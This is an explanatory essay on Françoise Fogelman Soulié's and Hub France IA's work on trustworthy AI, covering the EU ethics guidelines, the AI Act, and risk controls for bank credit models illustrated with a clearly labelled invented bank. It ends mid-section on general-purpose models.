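# Françoise Fogelman Soulié on trustworthy AI in practice

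## Who she is and where her views are recorded

Françoise Fogelman Soulié is a French specialist in machine learning and data mining. She co-founded Hub France IA, a French association of companies, start-ups and public bodies that build or use artificial intelligence, and is its scientific adviser. She was also a member of the expert group whose 2019 guidelines set out the European Union's working definition of trustworthy AI. She has since taken part in the Hub's work on how companies can meet that definition and comply with the EU's law on AI. Her name appears in the Hub's documents as Soulié-Fogelman, or sometimes just Soulié.

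Françoise Fogelman Soulié has moved between universities and software companies. According to *Françoise Soulie Fogelman*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site, she trained at the École normale supérieure, took a doctorate at Grenoble and taught at the University of Paris-Orsay as a mathematician working in computing, supervising twenty theses there. She founded Mimetics, whose software read printed characters, worked for the IT services firm Atos Origin, and then helped to manage KXEN, a data-mining company, until the German software group SAP bought it. She then worked on TeraLab, a big-data project of the Institut Mines-Télécom, and headed a data science team at Tianjin University in China. Her career is more an engineer's than a lawyer's or an ethicist's, and the documents that bear her name are mostly about practical problems, such as what to do with a model once its training data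 are out of date.

### The expert group and its guidelines

The European Commission created its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. It appointed 52 people from universities, civil society and industry after an open selection, FE News' *Université Paris-Saclay to advise EU on #AI strategy* reported. The group circulated a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments in an open consultation, and published its final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Lignes directrices en matière d'éthique pour une IA digne de confiance* (2019).

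The definition in that text has three conditions. Trustworthy AI is lawful, meaning it complies with all applicable laws and regulations; ethical, meaning it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in the social setting where people use it. A system can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a credit model may break no law when a bank installs it but still give worse and worse answers as customers' circumstances change.

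Under the ethical heading the experts put four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people should be able to find out how a system reaches its results). These are too general to build anything from, so the guidelines turn the three conditions into seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: the system respects fundamental rights, and people keep the ability to decide and to control it.
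- Technical robustness and safety: it withstands attacks, has a fallback plan, and gives accurate, reliable and reproducible results.
- Privacy and data governance: its operators protect personal data, look after the quality and integrity of all data, and control who has access.
- Transparency: people can trace how the system came to a result, get an explanation of it, and know what the system can and cannot do.
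- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: its makers avoid unfair bias, design for people of all abilities, and consult those whom the system affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being: they take account of its effects on the environment, on society and on democracy.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, its operators report and reduce harm, and people who suffer harm have a way to obtain redress.

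The requirements can conflict. For example, keeping long logs makes a system easier to trace but also makes personal data harder to protect. The experts recognised this and included the handling of trade-offs under accountability, which leaves the organisation concerned to weigh them.

The guidelines include a caveat that the members named in them support the overall framework but do not necessarily agree with every statement. Fogelman Soulié's membership is therefore good evidence that she accepted the framework, but poor evidence of what she thinks about any one requirement.

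The group then produced 33 recommendations on policy and investment. In July 2020, as its mandate ended, it also produced a study of three sectors and an assessment list known as ALTAI. The European Commission describes ALTAI as a checklist for developers and users of AI to assess themselves against the seven requirements. Its use was voluntary.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024, made part of this programme compulsory. Marion Ho-Dac, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, described the design of the proposed law in *Bulletin No 120* (2023) of AfIA, the French association for AI research. The law sorts systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places few requirements on low-risk systems. Most of its duties concern high-risk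 systems, for example in critical infrastructure, education or justice. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the person or company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider has to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document it, build in automatic logs, tell users what they need to know, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to show all this through a conformity assessment before the system reaches the market.

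An AI system's risk class depends on its use, whatever the technique. In banking, two models that work on the same customer's file can therefore fall into different classes. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, told firms in July that a system that assesses creditworthiness for access to essential services is high-risk. A system that only sets a price, such as the interest rate on a loan, is not high-risk, nor is one whose main purpose is to detect fraud.

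The legal duties for high-risk systems include oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, all of which come from the guidelines' seven requirements. Environmental well-being has no real counterpart among the duties. The duties also don't cover the many systems that are not classed as high-risk, whereas the experts wrote their guidelines for every kind of AI.

### Who wrote which document

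Most of the sources on Soulié-Fogelman's views are collective works, and her connection to their contents is much closer in some than in others.

Her connection to the earliest document, Hub France IA's *Questions sur la proposition de la Commission européenne* (2021), is the weakest. The Hub's working group on banking and auditability submitted these twelve pages of questions and recommendations in July 2021, in response to the Commission's consultation on the proposed law. The group describes itself as AI experts from three banks, BNP Paribas, La Banque Postale and Société Générale. The response names no individual, and the only contact it gives is the association's general address. Soulié-Fogelman may well have contributed, since the same group credited her on its next publication, but nothing in the response shows that she did, so its objections to the draft can only be attributed to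 the working group.

She is more closely connected with Hub France IA's *Position paper sur l'orientation générale de la proposition de règlement* (2023), a commentary on the version of the AI Act that EU governments had agreed in December 2022. She is listed first among the four contacts at the end, though a contact need not have written the text. The paper is credited to the members of the Hub's working group on the AI Act, with contributions from organisations such as the postal group La Poste, the railway company SNCF and the software firm Numalis. The press release, Hub France IA's *Un Position Paper sur l'AI Act* (2023), reports thirty co-signatories and again lists her first among the press contacts. She therefore represented the position publicly and presumably agreed with most of it.

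Soulié-Fogelman is named as a contributor only in Hub France IA's *Risk Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a forty-page white paper on finding and controlling the risks of AI in banks. She is last of the eight contributors, but that means little, because the list goes bank by bank and ends with the two people from the Hub, its managing director Caroline Chopinaud and Soulié-Fogelman. Another contributor, Thomas Bonnier, managed model risk at Société Générale. His slides, *Contrôle des risques IA* (Bonnier, 2023), explain how the group worked. The group met twice a month. Each bank drew up its own risks and controls, and the group merged the results into 35 risks and chose ten for closer treatment. BNP Paribas (2022) credits its data office and one of its risk teams with a share of the work, and the Hub with leading it. By these accounts, much of the raw material came from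 the banks. Outsiders cannot tell which passages owe something to Soulié-Fogelman, so it is safest to attribute the paper's views to the working group, to which she contributed.

The group published a sequel in July 2024, Hub France IA's *Opérationnaliser la gestion des risques des systèmes d'Intelligence Artificielle*, which looks for tools that would make compliance cheaper. It again credits eight contributors, but she is no longer among them and is listed as a reviewer.

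Hub France IA is an interested party. It had more than 300 members in 2025, including large companies and AI suppliers, according to its *Uniting the national AI ecosystem*. In *IA, Démocratie & Souveraineté* (2026), it describes its role as informing and influencing the debate on AI. It also has close ties with the banks. Rim Tehraoui, who reviewed the 2022 white paper as a former chief data officer of BNP Paribas, was the Hub's president by early 2025. When such a group reports that a rule is unworkable, it knows the work at first hand but would also bear the cost of complying. All four of these documents predate the publication of the final law, and some of the wording they criticise has since changed.

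Few documents carry her own name, and most of them concern subjects other than trustworthy AI. From 2020 she co-chaired a working group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body founded that June, with Jean-François Gagné, the founder of the Canadian company Element AI. GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020) describes the group's task as finding practical ways to turn AI research into products, and notes that both chairs had belonged to the Commission's expert group. The two presented this work on the OECD's AI blog in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work* (Soulié-Fogelman and Gagné). GPAI's page *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* names Laurence Liew of AI Singapore as her co-chair, and the later output listed there deals with intellectual property and the adoption of AI by small firms. The group's mandate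 included standards and self-certification, but as aids to bringing research to market.

Talks add little to the record of her views. At a Hub France IA evening in February 2025, she moderated a round table on what might come after large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The newsletter that reported it, *Quelle énergie à l'AI Action Summit !* (2025), includes none of her own remarks, and somebody else led the discussion of trustworthy AI later that evening. She also has no article in Annales des Mines' *Faire confiance au temps du numérique* (2021), a journal issue on digital trust. A longer article or interview in which she alone sets out a position on trustworthy AI is hard to find, if one exists.

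### The 2025 editorial

That leaves the one-page editorial of *Premiers pas vers l'IA de Confiance* ("first steps towards trustworthy AI"), a fifty-page guide for organisations that Hub France IA and the consulting firm Wavestone published in 2025. Soulié-Fogelman signed the editorial with Bertrand Cassar of La Poste, the Hub's vice-president for trustworthy AI, who had been one of the other three contacts on the 2023 position paper. The guide's credits list five project leads and thirteen contributors, and place Soulié-Fogelman and Cassar under "validation", so they approved the text but are not named as its writers.

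Soulié-Fogelman and Cassar note that trustworthy AI is a complex notion with several definitions, and argue that it goes beyond the "cadre normatif", or framework of norms. The French term covers technical standards as well as legal rules, as Nathalie Nevejans explains in her introduction to the AfIA bulletin. In their view, then, an organisation could comply with the law and hold the right certificates and still not have AI that deserves trust. It would also need to address security, robustness and ethical questions, train its staff, and be open about how it uses the technology. Above all, it would need its own governance, meaning internal people and procedures responsible for its AI. They want this from both providers and deployers (organisations that use a system under their own authority), and for minimal-risk systems as well as high-risk ones.

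The step from "beyond the norms" to "governance" is quick, and a single page has no room for cases or evidence, but there is a reasonable argument behind it. A law that concentrates on high-risk systems leaves a company to decide how to handle everything else it runs, and someone has to make that decision. Even for a high-risk system, a manager cannot rely on a file that was correct when the system went on the market to work out what to do when staff stop believing its results. The working group makes a similar point in the body of the guide, arguing that management boards and charters cannot create trust by decree and that people acquire it by using a system in their daily work.

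The weakness in such governance is the standard for judging it. Under the Hub France IA guide, each organisation should begin by defining its own principles of trustworthy AI, with the expert group's framework as the main reference. A company could therefore choose undemanding principles, follow them carefully, and call the result trustworthy. For high-risk systems, the condition of lawfulness sets a minimum standard. Below that class the minimum is much lower, and the approach in the editorial depends on the organisation's good faith.

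Soulié-Fogelman and Cassar also give trustworthy AI a political purpose. They write that building it is a way to preserve "notre autonomie stratégique" (our strategic autonomy) in the face of the world's technological powers. That fits the Hub's stated aim of a "sovereign" AI, but it does not follow from the 2019 definition, under which a system is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, whether or not it is European.

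They call the guide preliminary work and a first stage, but offer it as useful to organisations of every size. In its introduction, the working group says it chose a narrower target, large organisations, because they are often the first to try AI on a large scale and have more complicated governance. It left the particular problems of small and medium-sized organisations for later.

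## Building and running a system that a company can trust

A company with the kind of governance that Soulié-Fogelman and Cassar want still has to decide what its staff should check, and when. The most detailed answer Soulié-Fogelman helped write is the white paper on bank models. The French original, Hub France IA's *Contrôle des risques des systèmes d’Intelligence Artificielle* (2022), follows a machine-learning model (a program that finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases) through five stages: business objectives, data governance, modelling, IT deployment, and handover to the staff who will use it.

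Bonnier's slides, Hub France IA's *Contrôle des risques des systèmes d’IA* (2023), sort 27 of the group's 35 risks by stage. Nine concern data, more than any other stage. To choose its top ten, the group had each bank rank the risks from 1 to 10, then discussed the rankings until it had a common list. It relied on expert judgement of each risk's probability, its consequences and how well banks already controlled it. Hub France IA gives no count of incidents or losses, and lists the ten in the order of the process. It deliberately offers no universal scoring grid, because a risk's impact depends on the model and its use.

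Léa Deleris, a contributor from BNP Paribas, told the bank that the three banks' agreement had surprised and comforted her. Beyond modelling, they all worried most about data management and about colleagues who misunderstand what AI can do. Three French banks with similar rules and risk departments would tend to worry about the same things, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring. Although their list is good evidence of what practitioners see going wrong, it is weak evidence of which risks matter most, especially outside banking.

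To illustrate the controls, suppose a bank wants a model to approve or reject consumer loan applications. The bank and its figures below are invented.

### Choosing what to predict

A project can fail before anyone opens a data file if the team chooses the wrong target variable, which is the quantity that the model learns to predict. No algorithm can correct that mistake. The invented bank could predict whether a customer will ever pay late, but a customer who pays three days late after a holiday costs it almost nothing. It therefore decides to predict serious default, meaning a payment more than 90 days overdue.

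The working group wants business staff and developers to agree on a full description of the target and check that it matches what happens in practice. It also wants people from several departments to approve the project after seeing its scope. Hub France IA thinks media attention makes this more necessary, because people who know little about AI start projects to avoid being left behind.

### Data that people misread or never had

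In a large company, the people who supply data often do not know what the data mean. The group gives the example of a column called "Défaut" that does not hold the real defaults, which are stored elsewhere under a name such as "D_reel". A model trained on the wrong column may pass every later test, because the testers use the same column. The group recommends a dictionary that defines every variable, meetings with the business and IT teams, and a review of the inputs by someone outside the development team.

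Missing data are harder to deal with. A data protection officer may limit storage to three years when the developers need ten years of data to model slow processes. Credit models also have what Hub France IA calls selection bias, because a bank knows how its borrowers behaved but not how the applicants it rejected would have behaved. The invented bank has 100,000 past loans, of which 4,000 ended in default, but no outcomes for the people it turned away. Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes with a technique called reject inference, but the estimates depend on assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

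### Testing on data the model has not seen

A sufficiently complex model can memorize its training data. As a model grows more complex, its errors on those data keep falling, but its errors on new data start to rise. This is called overfitting, and developers usually guard against it by dividing the data at random. In the group's example, whose proportions are only illustrative, they train several candidate models on 70% of the data, use another 15% to choose the best one, and keep the last 15% for a final test. The final test needs separate data because the choice of model is already slightly fitted to the data used to make it. When data are scarce, developers can use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into groups, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each group has served as the test.

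The invented bank keeps 15,000 loans for its final test, and 600 of them ended in default. The model rejects 1,400 of the 15,000, including 420 of the 600 defaults. It is right in about 92% of cases. A model that approved everyone would be right in 96% but would catch no defaults. Hub France IA therefore warns against relying on accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. Two better measures are recall, the share of defaults that the model catches (420 of 600, or 70%), and precision, the share of its rejections that were defaults (420 of 1,400, or 30%). How to balance them depends on what a bad loan costs compared with turning away a good customer, so the business side has to help choose.

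With a random split, the test loans come from the same years as the training loans. A good result shows that the model can handle other customers from that period, but it is weaker evidence about next year's customers.

### Direct and indirect bias

Direct bias arises when developers give a model a sensitive variable such as sex. Indirect bias arises when other variables carry the same information, so deleting the sensitive one may not help. (The French text says that deletion "peut être suffisante", can be sufficient, because of these correlations, presumably a slip for "insufficient".) In the 2025 guide, Hub France IA cites a CV-sorting tool that Amazon built in 2014, which discriminated against women for technical jobs. Amazon's teams tried for three years to correct it and then gave up.

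To detect bias, the group compares a model's results between populations. Demographic parity requires the model to approve both populations at the same rate, while equal opportunity requires this only among people who repay their loans. Analysts often divide the lower rate by the higher and treat a result under 80% as a warning. Hub France IA notes that this threshold is a convention, with regulatory force only in the United States.

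| Approval rates (invented figures) | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent applicants | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Past borrowers who repaid | 96% | 89% | 0.93 |
| Recent applicants, after correction | 58% | 49% | 0.84 |

The invented bank fails demographic parity but passes equal opportunity. The pass is weak evidence of fairness, because the bank can only calculate equal opportunity for people it chose to lend to. Its analysts compare the inputs for men and women and find that "time in current job" penalises women who have changed jobs after parental leave. They replace it with the applicant's payment history and retrain the model. The ratio rises to 0.84, but recall falls from 70% to 68%.

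Developers can also change the training procedure so that it penalises unequal results, or adjust the model's outputs afterwards, for instance by setting a different approval threshold for each group. Each method can create new biases, and fairness measures often conflict. If two groups really repay at different rates, a model that approves the same share of good payers in each will usually have different overall approval rates for the two groups. Someone therefore has to choose a measure and defend it, within what discrimination law allows. The working group acknowledges that searching for every bias in every combination of groups "reste une utopie" (remains a utopia). Even if the ratio is 0.84 for women as a whole, it could be much worse for women under 25.

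### What Shapley values explain

A loan officer can read the reasons for a decision directly from a simple decision tree. With more complex models, developers need separate methods to reconstruct the reasons, and Shapley values are among the best known. They give each of the model's inputs a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose the invented bank's model used only income and existing debt. It estimates a 5% risk of default for the average applicant and 21% for one applicant. Given only that applicant's income, it would estimate 9%, and given only the debt, 11%. Income therefore adds 4 points when it comes first and 10 when it comes after debt, an average of 7. Debt adds 6 or 12 points, an average of 9. The two averages add up to the 16 points between 5% and 21%. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order.

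The officer now knows that debt weighed slightly more than income in the model's estimate. The calculation doesn't check whether 21% is correct, and a bad model produces values that look just as neat. The values also don't prove that paying off the debt would cut the risk by 9 points. To find out what change would have led to approval, the officer needs a counterfactual analysis, in which the developer alters the inputs and runs the model again.

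Explanation methods can also disagree. LIME fits a simple model around a single case, while SHAP estimates Shapley values. Hub France IA warns that the two may give different or even incoherent explanations of the same decision. It suggests checking whether similar cases get similar explanations, whether different methods agree on average, and whether a few variables are enough to explain the result. These checks can expose an unreliable explanation, but an explanation can still be misleading when several methods agree on it.

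### Deployment, attacks and drift

The bank can first run the model in "shadow mode", where it scores real applications while the existing process still makes the decisions. The bank can also release it to a few users at a time. Either way, the IT team has to confirm that the model it installs is the one the reviewers approved.

A model is vulnerable to some attacks that do not affect ordinary software. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data. In an oracle attack, someone sends the model many queries to extract information about it or its training data. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to get a different answer, as when a spammer changes one character to get a message past the filter. The danger depends largely on who has access to the model and its data, so much of the defence is ordinary IT security.

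Even without an attacker, a model can become less accurate as the world changes. Hub France IA wants a company to decide before launch who will monitor the model, which figures they will follow, what levels will trigger an alert, and what happens then. In the invented bank's final test, 1.4% of the loans that the corrected model approved ended in default. The bank sets a warning at 1.8%, and at 2.2% the person monitoring the model must ask its owner to order retraining. Eighteen months after launch, the figure reaches 2.6%, and the owner orders retraining. The default rate has nearly doubled, but the change sounds harmless when expressed as a drop in accuracy on approved loans from 98.6% to 97.4%.

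The bank could have noticed sooner. Defaults take months to appear, but the share of self-employed applicants had risen from 8% to 19% within weeks of the launch of a new online form. The group therefore recommends tracking the incoming data as well as the results. It also suggests comparing averaged Shapley values with those from the development period to see whether the model still relies on the same factors.

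Retraining brings its own problems, above all when it runs continuously and automatically. The model can go wrong quickly, attackers have more chances to manipulate it, and its own decisions determine which data it learns from next. The group recommends keeping a sturdier model in reserve and having people check an independent sample of cases. This works well for fraud, where staff can examine a fixed share of all transactions. It works less well for credit, because nobody can check the outcome of a loan that the bank never made. To get an unbiased sample, the bank would have to approve a few applicants whom the model rejects, and accept some losses. (Whether retraining calls for a new legal assessment is a separate matter.)

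### Handover, roles and overrides

Once the model is in use, many failures involve people. Users may not know whether to call the help desk or the developers about an absurd result. Hub France IA gives each model an owner on the business side, who must make sure that somebody is responsible for monitoring, user support, training and approving changes. A separate team reviews the model, and internal auditors check the work of both.

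The group also recommends recording how often staff override the model, and why, because the reasons can reveal a weakness that the overall figures hide. Suppose that in one month the invented bank's model handles 2,000 applications and loan officers override it 90 times, or 4.5%. Sixty of those overrides concern the 240 seasonal workers among the applicants, a rate of 25%, against less than 2% for everyone else. In nearly all their notes on these cases, the officers explain that the applicant's income is irregular from month to month but sufficient over the year. The developers use the notes to decide to add annual income to the inputs, since the override rate alone would have shown only that something was wrong with these cases.

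A low override rate is harder to interpret, because the model may be good or the officers may have stopped checking it. The group lists the second danger as automation bias, people's tendency to prefer a machine's result over their own critical judgement.

### The evidence on explanations and human review

The method relies on people to notice errors, but there is little evidence that they do. The 2022 white paper includes no trial in which staff caught more errors with explanations than without. Deleris told BNP Paribas that there had been a lot of academic research on explainable AI, but that few studies looked at its use in day-to-day operations. Her bank had studied what developers and users need from an explanation. Such research is useful for design, but people can find an explanation clear and still accept a wrong answer.

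Override records cannot show whether explanations help officers catch the model's errors, because they include only the errors that somebody suspected. Also, when an officer overrides the model, the bank eventually learns who was right only if the officer approved the applicant. A fairer test would use old cases with known outcomes. The bank could give its officers 200 such files, including 40 that the model got wrong, show explanations for half of the files, and count how many errors the officers catch in each half. Until a company has run a test like this, it has more reason to trust its outcome monitoring and independent samples than its explanations or the presence of a human reviewer.

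### From one model to a whole organisation

In the 2024 white paper, the working group attached a tool or document to each step, including a data dictionary, an inventory of models, a monitoring guide and a form on which users can report weaknesses. Hub France IA also notes that when a model retrains continuously, the company may be unable to keep the exact version that made a given decision, so it may need to store the explanation when the decision is made.

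The group also proposes a quick score to show which projects need close attention. The score combines ratings of a project's impact, its complexity and how hard it would be to monitor, each for example from 0 to 1. With a simple average, a project with the highest possible impact (1.0) but low scores for complexity (0.2) and monitoring difficulty (0.3) gets 0.5 and looks moderate, so a company would be wise to let a high impact score trigger a full review by itself.

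Hub France IA also looked at commercial software for managing all this and found that the products covered only parts of the process. It chose products that a member already used or made, so the finding is weak evidence about the wider market.

The 2025 guide recommends that a company first register all its AI systems, including those inside purchased software and "shadow AI", the tools that employees use without permission. The IT department will not know about all of them, so someone has to ask every team. A questionnaire, typically of 10 to 30 questions, then sorts the systems by legal risk class, use of personal data and exposure to cyberattack. Only the riskier systems get a detailed assessment, which the company repeats at each stage of a system's life. The questionnaire saves specialists' time, but a wrong answer can let a dangerous system skip the detailed assessment.

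Hub France IA also recommends a trustworthy-AI committee, with outside experts such as academics or philosophers, to set policy and settle difficult cases. Training should depend on how much AI affects each job. The guide suggests finding out what employees know by asking them to rate their own understanding and to answer practical questions, such as which of several familiar tools contain AI.

In the editorial, Soulié-Fogelman and Cassar write that building trustworthy AI means above all rejecting "l'illusion de la facilité", the illusion that it is easy.

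### Generative AI and agents

The working group designed its method for models that predict one thing, such as default, and whose predictions a bank can eventually check against what happened. The method is less suited to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Hub France IA acknowledges in the 2024 white paper that there is much less experience with the risks of generative AI. Defining the need, assigning an owner, controlling access and keeping a register still apply with little change.

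The data and testing stages are harder to apply to language models. A company that buys a language model rarely knows what data the supplier trained it on, so it cannot check the data for gaps or bias, or be sure that they did not include its test questions. Testing is also harder because there is often no single right answer. ROUGE-N, one measure that the group mentions, counts the word sequences that a generated summary shares with one written by a person, so a summary of a loan contract could score well and still get the interest rate wrong. Staff also override the system differently, by correcting a draft instead of reversing a decision, so the company would have to record what they corrected and why.

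The method is even harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and operate other software. The closest case in the 2022 white paper is a chain of two models, one that raises alerts and one that dismisses false alarms. Hub France IA warns that a change to either can make the other fail. An agent may take dozens of steps, each depending on the one before. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a twenty-step task has only about a 67% chance of being completed without an error. An override also comes too late once the agent has sent a payment. Companies therefore need to limit what an agent can access and require a person's approval before any action that is hard to undo. Limiting access also helps against attackers, who Hub France IA warns can use a compromised AI system with broad rights to reach the company's other systems.

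## What the law can ask of developers

Companies can ignore a white paper, but the AI Act makes several of the same checks legal duties for high-risk systems. Soulié-Fogelman discussed the proposed law in *Regulation Should Not Hurt Innovation* (2022), a short interview published by UnternehmerTUM, a Munich centre for start-ups. She said that Europe needs regulation so that people trust AI to be fair and beneficial, but that it should not hurt innovation or the economy. She expected the law to have a very significant economic impact and wanted someone to follow its implementation carefully, but she did not name any duty she would drop. Asked what keeps European companies from adopting AI, she mainly blamed the fragmented European market, which makes data, investment and well-paid jobs harder to find. She did not list regulation as an obstacle, though the law was still a proposal at the time.

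The Hub's working groups were more specific about what they wanted to change.

### The banks' position in 2021

In its July 2021 response, the banking group at Hub France IA agreed that AI needs regulation and that a law should sort systems by risk. It doubted that ex ante duties, which a provider must meet before a system reaches the market, could work across such a wide field. The group argued that the real risk of a technology depends on how people use it, so heavy ex ante duties might only push innovation out of Europe. It considered many of the requirements "irréalisables en pratique" (unachievable in practice) and preferred principles that companies could fit into their existing procedures. It wanted the full rules to apply only to a very short list of uses. For other high-risk uses, the law would set out good practice and let companies decide how to follow it.

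This preference is hard to reconcile with the group's other requests. In nine of its 13 recommendations, the group asks the Commission to specify something more precisely, and in the other four to narrow a rule or exempt a use. A principle such as "keep suitable records" is easy to adapt to a bank, but the bank and its supervisor may disagree about what is suitable. The group itself called legal uncertainty a serious danger to investment.

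The three banks wanted the law to cover small suppliers as well as large ones, despite their interest in lighter rules. That protects customers, but it also suits a bank that already has auditors and lawyers, because the same fixed costs would be much harder for a ten-person competitor to bear.

### What counts as AI

The 2021 draft defined AI by listing three kinds of techniques in an annex: machine learning, systems based on logic or rules, and statistical methods. Banks had used the last two for decades. The group asked whether even a solvency calculation in an Excel file would fall under the law, and recommended keeping only machine learning in the definition.

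The final Act has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system mainly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. A spreadsheet that rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 35% of income should therefore fall outside the definition. Logistic regression, a standard method of credit scoring, is harder to classify because people choose which of an applicant's characteristics to include, but a computer calculates the weight of each one from past loans. The method multiplies each characteristic by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default.

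*Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), by the French supervisor ACPR, still described the position as uncertain for everyone. It called the Act's seven-part definition hard to apply and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on it ambiguous. European banking and insurance authorities had tried and failed to get the law changed through the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus.

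The banks' best argument for an exemption is that their staff and auditors understand these older methods well. However, the group had also argued that risk depends on use. When a bank refuses someone a mortgage, the harm is the same whether it used a logistic regression or a neural network.

### Data without errors, and a duty of means

The draft required training and test data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The banking group objected that every dataset contains errors and bias. If the invented bank's 100,000 past loans had 50 fields each and one field in 1,000 were wrong, the data would contain 5,000 errors, spread over about 4,900 loans. The bank would have to check every file to find them all. Its data could also never be complete, because they lack outcomes for rejected applicants.

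Article 10 of the final Act only requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", given the system's purpose. This addresses the objection, but there is no evidence that the banks' response caused the change.

The group was less convincing on bias, where it wanted to limit the search to the sensitive variables defined in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR's special categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. Read literally, this recommendation would not have required a bank to look for bias against women that a credit model can pick up from how long applicants have held their jobs.

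Hub France IA's AI Act group was more careful in its *Position paper on general approach of the proposed Artificial intelligence Act*, the English version of the 2023 paper. It welcomed what it called an obligation of means on bias. In French law, an obligation of means requires someone to make proper efforts, as a doctor must treat a patient with care, whereas an obligation of result requires them to achieve the outcome. The governments' text required providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety or to lead to illegal discrimination, but not to guarantee that none remained.

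A duty of means is a sensible limit, given how hard bias is to find and measure, but it can become a formality if it requires only an examination. The final Act also requires providers to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. Discrimination law still applies to the outcome, so a bank whose model illegally disadvantages women cannot defend itself by showing that it looked for bias.

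A developer needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity to compare results between ethnic groups. The AI Act group therefore welcomed permission to process sensitive data when strictly necessary for correcting bias. According to ACPR, the 2026 amendments extend this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. They do not extend the duty to deal with bias, so a company may run such tests on systems outside the high-risk class but does not have to.

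### Records and secrets

The draft's Article 12 required high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. The banking group asked how far back the records had to go, and whether a bank had to keep the logs of every test and all its original training data. It doubted that anyone could store the history of data and models for 20 million customers, and warned that long storage could conflict with the GDPR.

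Storage is probably the smaller problem. If a bank kept 1,000 numbers on each of 20 million customers, at eight bytes per number, one copy would take 160 gigabytes, and monthly copies for ten years would take about 19 terabytes. A large bank can afford that, although full transaction records would need more space. The conflict with data protection is harder to solve, because the GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need.

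The group also attacked the most demanding reading of the clause. The draft required logs of the system in operation and a level of traceability suited to its purpose, which is much less than keeping everything. But it gave no period, so the question about how far back to go was fair. The final Act sets a general minimum of six months for logs, subject to data protection law, and lets banks keep theirs under the record-keeping rules of financial law. The invented bank may learn only after a year or more that a borrower has defaulted, so it would have to keep its logs longer than six months to find out why the model approved that borrower.

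The group objected to Article 13, on transparency, because it thought detailed instructions could help people attack AI systems, especially those that detect fraud or money laundering. The danger depends on who reads the instructions, and Article 13 requires the provider to inform the organisation that uses the system, not the public. A bank that builds its own system would be writing the instructions for its own staff.

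The final Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Explaining a decision does little harm in credit scoring, because an applicant who learns that debt led to a refusal may pay some of it off, which the bank should welcome. In fraud detection, however, a forger who learns that the system compares the fonts on payslips can change the font.

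### Credit scoring and fraud detection

The Act's Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, including credit scoring. The banking group asked how far the credit-scoring category extended. It also feared that anti-fraud and anti-money-laundering systems would count as high-risk under the law enforcement heading, and asked for an explicit exemption.

Most of the answers are in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May. The final version may differ, and guidelines do not bind the courts.

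| The banks' question in 2021 | The Commission's draft answer in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does the category cover all credit? | It covers ordinary loans, mortgages, overdrafts and card limits, but not travel loans, premium cards or margin credit for trading. |
| Does it cover monitoring after a loan is granted? | No, if the system only monitors credit exposure for internal prudential purposes. |
| What if one model does both? | The system is high-risk, but only its credit-scoring purpose has to meet the requirements. |
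| Does it cover one-person businesses? | Sole traders count as natural persons, but a system that uses only business data falls outside. So does a loan to a company, even if the bank assesses its owner. |
| Does it cover fraud detection? | No, if that is the system's main purpose, even if the result is later used in a credit assessment. |
| Does it cover systems against money laundering? | Only if the same system is also meant to assess creditworthiness. |

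The banks therefore got most of what they asked for on fraud, and the Act itself contains the exception for detecting financial fraud. Life and health insurers did less well, because the Act lists their risk assessment and pricing as high-risk, although the AI Act group had questioned whether they belonged on the list. According to ACPR, an insurer's system that assesses risks or sets prices remains high-risk even when its main function is to detect fraud.

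Some of the law's distinctions are hard to defend. A sole trader's business debts are usually also personal debts, so a score based only on business data can still decide whether that person gets credit. A false fraud alert can stop an honest applicant from getting a loan, just as a low credit score can, yet the provider of the fraud system is exempt from the duties on data, logs and oversight. There are good reasons to keep the details of fraud detection secret, but they do not justify exempting these systems from tests for bias.

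A bank cannot take its credit-scoring system out of the high-risk class just by having an employee approve each decision. The European Commission states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that it will treat several linked systems as one if together they influence a decision about a person. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, and this exemption is similar to an exclusion for "purely accessory" outputs that the Hub welcomed in 2023. But it does not apply to profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, which credit scoring normally involves.

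For banks, the high-risk class is fairly small. ACPR notes that the financial categories in this class are not where institutions use AI most, and that existing financial rules already contain very similar requirements. This supports the group's claim that banks were partly prepared for the law, and makes it less plausible that the duties as a whole are unworkable for them.

### Models whose uses nobody can foresee

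A credit model has one purpose, but a large language model can summarise a novel, write code or rank job applicants. In December 2022, EU governments agreed on a text that would have extended high-risk requirements to such general-purpose systems if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. The Commission would have adapted the details later.

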